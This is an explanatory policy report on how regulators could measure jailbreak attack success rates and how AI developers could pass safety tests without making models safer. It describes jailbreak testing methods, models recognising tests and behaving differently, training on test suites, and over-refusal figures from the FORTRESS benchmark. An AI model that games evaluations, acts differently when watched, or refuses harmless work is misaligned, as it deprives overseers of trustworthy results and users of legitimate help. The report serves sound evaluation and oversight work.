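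Other developers want some of the same things. In September OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also supports the outside safety reviews in the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that act with two other bills. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

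### Whether one pass can excuse another failure

The main objection to combined rules is that they could bring the burdens of both approaches without the benefits of either. Developers would have to pay for both tests and paperwork, though they could use some of the same evidence for each. A company might also answer a bad test result with an excellent risk plan, or defend careless procedures by pointing to a good score.

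Whether that defence works depends on how the law connects the two requirements.

| Design | Who sets the required level | Who tests | What follows from failure | Can good procedures excuse a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score within a wider duty | Regulator | Regulator or licensed tester | No release until the model passes | No, if the law requires both |
| Safety case | Developer proposes, regulator decides | Developer, ideally with outside review | Regulator rejects the release | Yes, if they convince the reviewer |
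| Publication, as Bowen and colleagues propose | Nobody | Developer | Penalties only for failing to report | There is no pass mark to fail |
| Safeguard levels, as GovAI sketches them | Open | Developers report, evaluators judge | Open | Depends on how evaluators combine the results |
| Private governance, as Ball proposes | Private body | Private body | Loss of certificate and legal protection | Yes, in a lawsuit over misuse |
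| Amodei's outline | Government | Agencies or licensed organisations | Government can block the model | Depends on the meaning of "unacceptable risk" |

The risk is clearest in Ball's scheme. If Tern had a valid certificate and an attacker used its chatbot to poison hundreds of people, the victims could sue Tern only if the law limited the protection or they showed something as serious as gross negligence. The scheme offers companies this protection in return for good procedures, to persuade them to join voluntarily.

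Composite scores can hide the same problem. Suppose evaluators give Tern 9 out of 10 for its monitoring and access controls but 3 out of 10 for resistance to attack. The average is 6, which sounds acceptable. If the overall score were the lower of the two, Tern would get a 3 and could raise it only by improving its resistance to attack. Using the lowest score is harsh, but it suits cases where attackers look for the weakest point.

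A law can prevent this trade by letting an agency act on any single failure. Anthropic's framework lists four separate grounds for action, including missing reports, an unqualified evaluator and a finding of significant catastrophic risk. A complete set of documents would not cancel that finding. However, one of the limits the framework suggests would let the agency act only on these grounds and not on its own assessment. The agency could then do nothing about a dangerous model that both the developer and the evaluator had wrongly judged safe.

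A regulator could reasonably let a developer offset a poor test result with another safeguard, provided that someone has tested that safeguard too. Tern's policy of banning attackers after five attempts, for example, reduces the danger from a 5% attack success rate. A well-written risk plan, a signed approval or a full set of training records shouldn't offset a poor result, because it doesn't stop anyone from getting dangerous help.

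## When attack success rates can be compared across developers

A pass mark treats developers fairly only if the same score means the same thing for each. Suppose Tern reports an attack success rate of 4% and a rival reports 9%. Differences in testing could explain the gap, even if Tern's chatbot is no safer. The rival may have tried each harmful request 50 times while Tern tried it once, or the rival's judge may have counted vague answers as successful attacks when Tern's judge did not. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have flaws like these, and they find examples in widely cited research.

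### What an attack success rate estimates

The argument starts from medical trials. Researchers who give a new drug to 500 patients use the survival rate to estimate how well the drug would work in all similar patients. A test on 400 harmful requests likewise estimates how often an attack would succeed on the wider range of requests they represent. The quantity being estimated depends on the harmful requests, the attacker's knowledge and resources, the model's settings, the definition of success, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result. Changing any of these can change the rate even though the model is the same.

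Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being measured are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A larger sample can't fix a failure of either condition.

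An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about politics from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category, but many of the responses counted as successes may have been reasonable answers to acceptable questions.

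Comparisons between domains raise a similar problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The paper likens this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. FAR.AI's July comparison gave every model the same requests within each domain, so this problem doesn't affect its ranking of models, though it does affect any claim that a model's defences are weaker in one domain than in another.

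### How repeated tries change the rate

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request has the same 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer on every try (p = 0.01), and the tries are independent, then it has a 98% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 392 tries (K = 392). A tester who makes that many tries and needs only one to work will therefore almost always count the request as a success.

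Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Their method drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from these two figures which method is better. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 and drew 50 responses to each, using settings that made the responses vary a lot. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge.

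*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect on another set of 50 plain requests. With one response per request, none of the three judges counted any successes against Llama 2. With 100 responses per request, one judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each response was, counted a success on half of the requests.

A single-try attack success rate applies to an attacker who asks once and gives up, while a many-try rate applies to a persistent one. Both are valid, but a regulator learns very little by comparing one developer's single-try rate with another's many-try rate. The number of tries can even reverse the ranking. Suppose each try at a harmful request has a 1% chance of working on Tern's chatbot, while 5% of requests always work on a rival's and the rest never do. On a single try, Tern's rate is 1% and the rival's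 is 5%. After 392 tries at each request, Tern's is 98% and the rival's is still 5%.

The regulator can't convert one kind of rate into the other by putting the average into the simple formula, because requests differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). For a large number of tries at one request, the chance of at least one success is approximately:

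1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If α is 0.1 and β is 9.9, the average chance of success per try is again 1%, but at least one of 392 tries succeeds for only about 31% of requests, because the attack almost never works on most requests.

A tester can also require every try to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses this stricter rule to measure whether an attack is reliable. If each try has a 50% chance of success and the tester makes ten, the rate is 99.9% when one success is enough and 0.1% when all ten must succeed. A developer could report either figure as its "attack success rate".

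### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even if two developers use the same requests and number of tries, their attack success rates depend on the judge. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 responses and 200 are real successes. A judge with a TPR of 80% counts 160 of them. If its FPR is 10%, it also counts 80 of the 800 failures. The measured rate is 24%, although the true rate is 20%. In general:

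Expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. A regulator who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference in errors.

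Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight jailbreak methods. The simplest judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and gave one method a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that rated how specific and convincing the responses were gave the same method 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses, and 31 just restated the request. The absence of a refusal is therefore a poor guide to whether the model helped.

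Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods on two sets of responses already labelled by people. Five of the methods need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, so differences between them came from the method. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in the first set and 95.2% in the second. Mu warns that the developers of JADES created the first set, which could have favoured it, but JADES also came first on the second, which a competitor created.

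The second set contains 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 as successes. Mu's figures imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, counted about 85 successes, of which only 55 were real. It also missed 18 real successes, which offset most of the 30 false ones, so its overall rate of 26% was close to the true 22%. If a model had no real successes, nothing would offset the false ones, and the judge would wrongly count about 12% of the failures in a set like this as successes, compared with 3.9% for JADES. A harmless model could therefore exceed a 5% limit under the JailbreakBench judge but stay below it under JADES, if it gave similar borderline responses and few outright refusals.

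A regulator who knows a judge's error rates can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this correction and a way to calculate its margin of error. Testers estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one labelled sample for every developer can make the comparison worse. In a test on biology exam questions, a shared correction ranked the weaker of two models higher, with high confidence. The smaller the gap between TPR and FPR, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own. The labelled sample should therefore include enough responses from each developer's model to check whether the error rates differ.

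### What FAR.AI's judge may have missed

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good case for applying the formula because Timm and colleagues published their judge's error rates. People labelled 600 responses, then rechecked every label that differed from the judge's. The judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so its TPR was 76.4%. The table shows the attack success rates the judge would produce, on average, if those error rates applied equally to every response.

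| True success rate | Expected measured rate | Expected successes on 72 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 39.4% | 28.3 |
| 75% | 57.9% | 41.7 |
| 98% | 74.9% | 53.9 |
| 100% | 76.4% | 55.0 |

To count as universal, a jailbreak needs at least 54 successes on a domain's 72 requests (75%). By these figures, a jailbreak that really worked on 75% of requests would usually fall well short, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold on average. The judge understates high rates and slightly overstates those below about 9%, so strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

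However, the judge's errors are probably not uniform across domains. It missed 33.3% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. If it missed a third of biology successes at random, then even for a jailbreak that worked on every request, the judge would count 48 successes on average, and 54 or more less than one time in ten. This casts some doubt on FAR.AI's finding that all four models withstood its attacks in biology.

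Other evidence suggests that the biology safeguards probably are stronger. The same judge did find universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. And when Timm and colleagues sent plain requests with no jailbreak, every provider's system blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model generated an answer, while Grok's and Gemini's blocked none of the cyber requests. The finding of "no universal jailbreaks" is still less certain than it sounds.

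The results for plain requests also suggest that false positives are uneven. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 requests ten times and counted it as answered if any response passed the judge. If the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of failures at random, they would have counted about a fifth of the requests that reached a model as answered, but they counted only one for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A plain refusal is presumably easier to judge than a strange response to a jailbreak.

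Timm and colleagues do not correct their counts or costs for these errors. They acknowledge that the true number of jailbreaks may be higher, but say that the errors don't affect the comparison between models. This is reasonable for Grok and Gemini, since the judge missed similar shares of successes on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). For Claude and GPT, the judge's miss rate is unknown because people found no successes in a random sample of 200 responses. That sample came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the models at the top of the leaderboard. Still, finding no successes in 200 responses makes it unlikely that the judge's errors explain the large gap between the two pairs of developers.

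### The MLCommons benchmark and its negative gaps

MLCommons released the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the same requests altered with known jailbreaks, an average Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

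The gap was negative for three of the eight models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. They may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their responses. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

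A regulator needs to know whether an attack failed because of the safeguards or because the model misunderstood the request, since a model that resists only through misunderstanding may become easier to break as it becomes more capable. CSET, like Bowen and colleagues, suggests also testing the model without its safeguards. If the model still fails to answer an altered request, the failure should not be attributed to the safeguards.

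Two tests of the same model can give very different results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the models with a negative gap, yet low-skill attackers almost always succeeded against it in FAR.AI's Security Stress Test. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different things. A developer choosing which result to show a regulator would pick the more favorable one.

The judge's measured error rates are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues found that the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If those rates applied throughout the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe response would still score about 37.9%. The measured average under attack was 18.65%, and correcting it with the formula gives a true rate of minus 42%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of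 safe responses in the benchmark than in the sample that people labelled, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals.

Maple and colleagues say that the unsafe-response rates are not precise but that the judge was stable enough for relative grades, which compare each model with a reference model. This comparison does not remove all of the judge's error, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose the reference model's true unsafe rate is 2% and Tern's is 8%, and the judge flags 80% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones from each model. The measured rates would be 11.4% and 15.6%. Tern's true rate is four times the reference model's, which would be graded "Poor", the benchmark's lowest grade. Its measured rate is only 1.4 times the reference model's, so it would be graded "Good".

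The choice of attacks can also favour some developers. The team normally excludes any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, because attacks developed on one model may work unusually well against it. After the test, the team discovered that it had broken this rule for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It kept the result because the overlap affected one of the 11 attacks and did not change the grade. It will check for such overlaps before future tests.

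An earlier release of the benchmark found an average gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 points as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. They are also withholding each model's results for individual categories until they can publish margins of error. With 24 requests per category, those margins would be wide. For example, the 1.56% baseline for violent crime is three unsafe responses out of 192 across all eight models.

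### Sampling error near a pass mark

A small sample can give a misleading result even if every answer is judged correctly. China's standard requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable in each of two checks, which can use as few as 1,000 questions each. The table shows how often a service would pass, assuming the questions are independent random draws and all answers are judged correctly.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both |
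|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 89.9% | 48% | 23% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A service at 89% should fail, but it would pass a single check about one time in six. Requiring services to pass two checks nearly eliminates that error but makes it more common to fail a service that should pass. A service at 91% would fail almost a quarter of the time.

For severe misuse, a regulator might want no successful attacks. If 300 independent tries all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no successes in only about 5% of such tests. But 300 failures don't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would produce the same result 22% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the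 tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

These calculations treat every try as independent. Trying ten jailbreaks on each of 30 requests also gives 300 tries, but they provide much less information if the model handles similar requests in similar ways. The tester would have to account for this when calculating the margin of error.

Telling two good developers apart takes still more data. Suppose Tern's chatbot fails on 20 of 400 requests and a rival's fails on 28 of 400, for rates of 5% and 7%. The margin of error on the two-point difference is about 3.3 points, so the regulator can't tell which is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, it would need about 2,200 requests for each chatbot, or fewer if it gave both the same requests and compared the results request by request.

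### What a regulator must fix in advance

A regulator who wants to hold developers to one pass mark has to settle the following before it sees any results:

- The bank of harmful requests in each domain, with experts confirming that a full answer to each would be dangerous.
- The version of the product, its settings and its safeguards, which should match what customers can get.
- The attacks and the attacker's budget, with no attacks tuned on only some of the developers' models.
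- The number of tries at each request, and whether one success is enough.
- A written definition of success, and a judge chosen to fit it.
- The number of responses from each developer that people will label to check the judge, and the method of correcting for its errors.
- The sample size, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is close to the pass mark.

The last decision, how confident the regulator must be that a chatbot meets the standard, is partly political. Suppose the pass mark is 5% and the test has 1,000 independent requests. If the regulator only compares the score with the pass mark, Tern may have up to 50 successful attacks. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that Tern's true rate is below 5%, it can allow only 38. Under the stricter rule, a chatbot with a true rate of 4% would fail more than half the time, although it meets the standard. A larger sample would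 reduce these wrongful failures but cost more.

The simplest way to keep these choices the same is for one tester to examine every developer. CSET's workshop participants agreed that there were no established best practices for red-teaming, so developers that test themselves will probably make different choices even if they are honest. If the regulator lets them run their own tests, it should at least require them to keep every response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that testers often can't repair a bad comparison afterwards because they didn't save detailed enough records. The regulator could then apply one judge to all the saved responses, though it could not add tries that a developer never made.

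Some uses of attack success rates need less precision. The gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 on FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks is too large to plausibly be sampling error, so a regulator could use it to decide which developer to investigate first. Barring a chatbot from sale for scoring 5.3% instead of 5% would require a much better test than any described here.

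## How a developer can pass without making its model safer

Suppose attacks on Tern's model succeed 12% of the time and the limit for passing is 5%. Its engineers could spend months improving the safeguards, or they could train the model on the regulator's own questions, make it refuse far more requests, or send officials a different version from the one customers use. The model might also behave unusually well because it recognises the test, even if nobody at Tern intended this. Tern could also pass a review of its documents without making the model safer, by promising very little in its risk plan, summarising its evidence too favourably, or deciding that a rule doesn't apply to it.

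### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company that tuned a product to its test. The United States limits the nitrogen oxides a diesel car may emit, and laboratories checked cars by running them on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

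The laboratory measurements were accurate, so better laboratory equipment would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, two Volkswagens were far above the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Officials then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars, to little effect. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

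The emissions limit was sound, but officials tested cars in conditions that a computer could easily tell apart from normal driving. An attack suite has the same weakness.

### Training on the test

If officials publish their attack suite, Tern can train its model to refuse those exact prompts. MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks secret partly for this reason. Maple and colleagues explain that MLCommons' separate safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. China's standard offers less protection, because a provider that tests itself can write its own questions and could train its model on them before the test.

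A developer that trains its model to refuse published jailbreaks is partly doing what the regulator wants. This training becomes a problem when the model learns to refuse those particular prompts but still complies with slightly different ones.

A regulator can check whether a developer has only fitted its model to the published attacks by testing it on attacks the developer has never seen. Suppose a developer called Tern has an attack success rate of 2% on the published attacks and 10% on a secret set, while its rivals' rates rise from 3% to 4%. The secret attacks may be slightly harder, which would explain only about one percentage point of Tern's eight-point rise.

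There seems to be no public case of a developer training on a jailbreak suite to pass it. This is only mildly reassuring, because no Western law yet makes a model's release depend on a score on a common test, so developers have had less reason to try.

### Refusing anything that looks suspicious

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Tern wouldn't go that far, but it could block whole subjects or train the model to reject any message that resembles a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to reject such messages even when the underlying request is harmless. This could explain why some models in their benchmark did better under attack than on plain requests.

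Refusing such messages can still be a useful defence, because ordinary customers rarely phrase a harmless question like an attack. It fails if attackers can reword their messages enough to avoid recognition. To check whether Tern's chatbot is reacting to the form of a message or to the danger of the request, a tester could apply the same jailbreaks to harmless requests. If the chatbot refused those just as often, it would be reacting to the form.

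*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, shows why a pass mark needs a second measure. It pairs each of 500 hostile prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one pair matches a request for a plan to repeat a famous crime with a request for a historical account of it. For each hostile prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gave real help. Three language models answered the questions by majority vote, and the percentage of "yes" answers was the response's risk score. The over-refusal score was the percentage of harmless prompts that a model declined.

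The scores below are historical and cover five of the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, all released between May 2024 and April 2025.

| Model | Average risk score (0 to 100, lower is safer) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

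If a regulator had set a pass mark of 15 for risk, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed, and it refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests, compared with a median of 3.2%. Those refusals were probably excessive caution rather than an attempt to pass, since no such mark existed. But the developer of o1 could have met the mark by making its model equally cautious, without making it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Adding a limit on refusals of harmless requests, such as the 5% in China's standard, would prevent this.

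Scale AI, which created the *Fortress* benchmark and runs its leaderboard, publishes risk scores for newer models but over-refusal scores only for older ones. The risk scores are 13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.24 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the margins of error overlap, so the order of the three means little. Without over-refusal scores, readers can't tell how much of these models' safety comes from refusing harmless requests.

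The leaderboard's scoring rules also have a loophole for providers whose filters block prompts before the model can respond. Scale AI gives a blocked hostile prompt a risk score of zero but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get the best possible score, zero, for both risk and refusals. A regulator could fix this by counting every unanswered harmless request as a refusal, whether the model or a filter stopped it.

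### A special version for the testers

Tern could give officials a chatbot with stricter filters than its customers get. If officials test over the internet, Tern could also recognise their accounts and turn on extra filters only for them, much as Volkswagen's software did. Providers already send different requests to different models for legitimate reasons. For example, Anthropic's service passed Adam Gleave's question about sake to an older model.

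There seems to be no public case of a developer submitting a specially tuned model to a test of safeguards. The closest public precedent in AI comes from a popularity ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It came second. The version that Meta released for download ranked far lower when the site added it. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but many readers took the rank as a result for the public model.

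A developer can also mislead officials without building anything special, by submitting only the most restricted version it sells. GovAI's proposal for separate reports on each version would prevent this.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can behave differently in a test even if its developer doesn't want it to. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92.

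Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In experiments reported in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning showed that they recognised the test than when it did not.

There is much less public evidence about how recognising a test affects attack success rates. A model might refuse more because the test seems to reward refusal, or comply more because a request in a test can't hurt anyone. Attack suites are probably easy to recognise, since they consist of hundreds of blunt requests for dangerous help in quick succession.

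Testers can disguise a test suite by scattering its prompts among ordinary questions and copying the style of real conversations. They can't be sure the disguise worked, because a model may recognise a test even if its reasoning contains no mention of it. Penalties are also less useful here than they were against Volkswagen, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests on purpose, while possibly nobody at Tern knows that its chatbot behaves better for officials.

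### Frameworks that promise little

A law such as California's requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The simplest way to comply is to write an undemanding framework, so how much this requirement achieves depends on the frameworks' wording.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025 (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each framework scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it did not mention the topic. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

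Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues rated.

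The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard borrowed from much older industries, and the pattern of weaknesses is more informative. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If Tern promised to keep the risk of misuse "acceptable", an auditor would struggle to prove that it had broken the promise.

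A developer can also weaken its commitments before they take effect. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing results.

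A regulator who used these ratings as a pass mark would give developers a new way to cheat. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Tern could copy those passages in an afternoon without changing its safeguards. The researchers say they assessed only the written commitments, not whether the procedures were any good or whether anyone followed them.

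### Summaries that leave out the awkward part

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low, but it based this on evidence beyond the report, including its own tests. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

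According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

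In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It agreed with the company that they posed a low catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's public report had left out the company's own doubt about whether the speed-up was less than twofold.

None of this proves an intention to mislead, but Tern could report its attack success rate in the same way. If its tests gave estimates between 4% and 7%, it could write that the rate was "below 5% in our main analysis" and leave the other results in a private appendix. The sentence would be true, but a regulator who read only the public version would think the chatbot had passed comfortably.

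### Deciding that the rule does not apply

New York City's law on hiring software shows how companies can avoid a testing requirement before there is any result to judge. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish it. They must also notify job applicants. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so employers can comply with it whatever the audit finds.

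For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor in a decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test. Two companies could use identical software and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have completed an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

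The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported a ratio above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum in US discrimination cases. If a tool selected 50% of men and 35% of women, its ratio would be 0.7. Employers with ratios below 0.8 had good reason not to publish, because the audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

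In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could find only 116 public audits from the first 16 months of New York City's AI hiring law, and they describe extensive difficulties in collecting them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

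The state laws on frontier AI are harder to escape in this way, because their coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which officials can check. Developers still have discretion over less measurable terms, such as whether a risk is "material". An outcome-based rule would have the same weakness if developers could decide which of their products the test covered.

### A safety case that became paperwork

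The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, explains how several organisations produced and approved the flawed safety case for the aircraft that burned over Afghanistan. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". It did not tell the Ministry how many remained. The Ministry's project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ should not have supported it. Haddon-Cave concluded that the work had become a paperwork and box-ticking exercise.

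A reader with no expertise in aircraft could have counted the unresolved hazards and seen that the safety case was unfinished. The independent adviser added little because it didn't read the safety case that way. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. For Tern's safety case, a regulator could ask for a list of every attack that worked and what the engineers did about each, and reject the case if entries were blank.

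### Remedies

A regulator can keep its tests secret so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy is hard to maintain. Prompts sent to a hosted chatbot reach the developer's servers, where its staff can save them. Officials could use each batch of prompts only once, or run a copy of the model and its filters on government computers. Changing the prompts also helps a regulator respond to new attacks, though it makes results harder to compare from year to year. Developers will object that they can't challenge a test they haven't seen. MLCommons offers a reasonable compromise by withholding its attacks from the public but keeping the evidence for authorised auditors to review.

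The best remedy for special versions is to repeat the official test on the product that customers use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed in the official test, and 60 succeed when testers send the same prompts from ordinary accounts. The gap is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Tern might have an innocent explanation, such as an update between the two tests, so the regulator would need a dated record of every version. Tern's monitors might also ban the testers for misuse, which would count in Tern's favour, but the testers would need enough accounts to finish.

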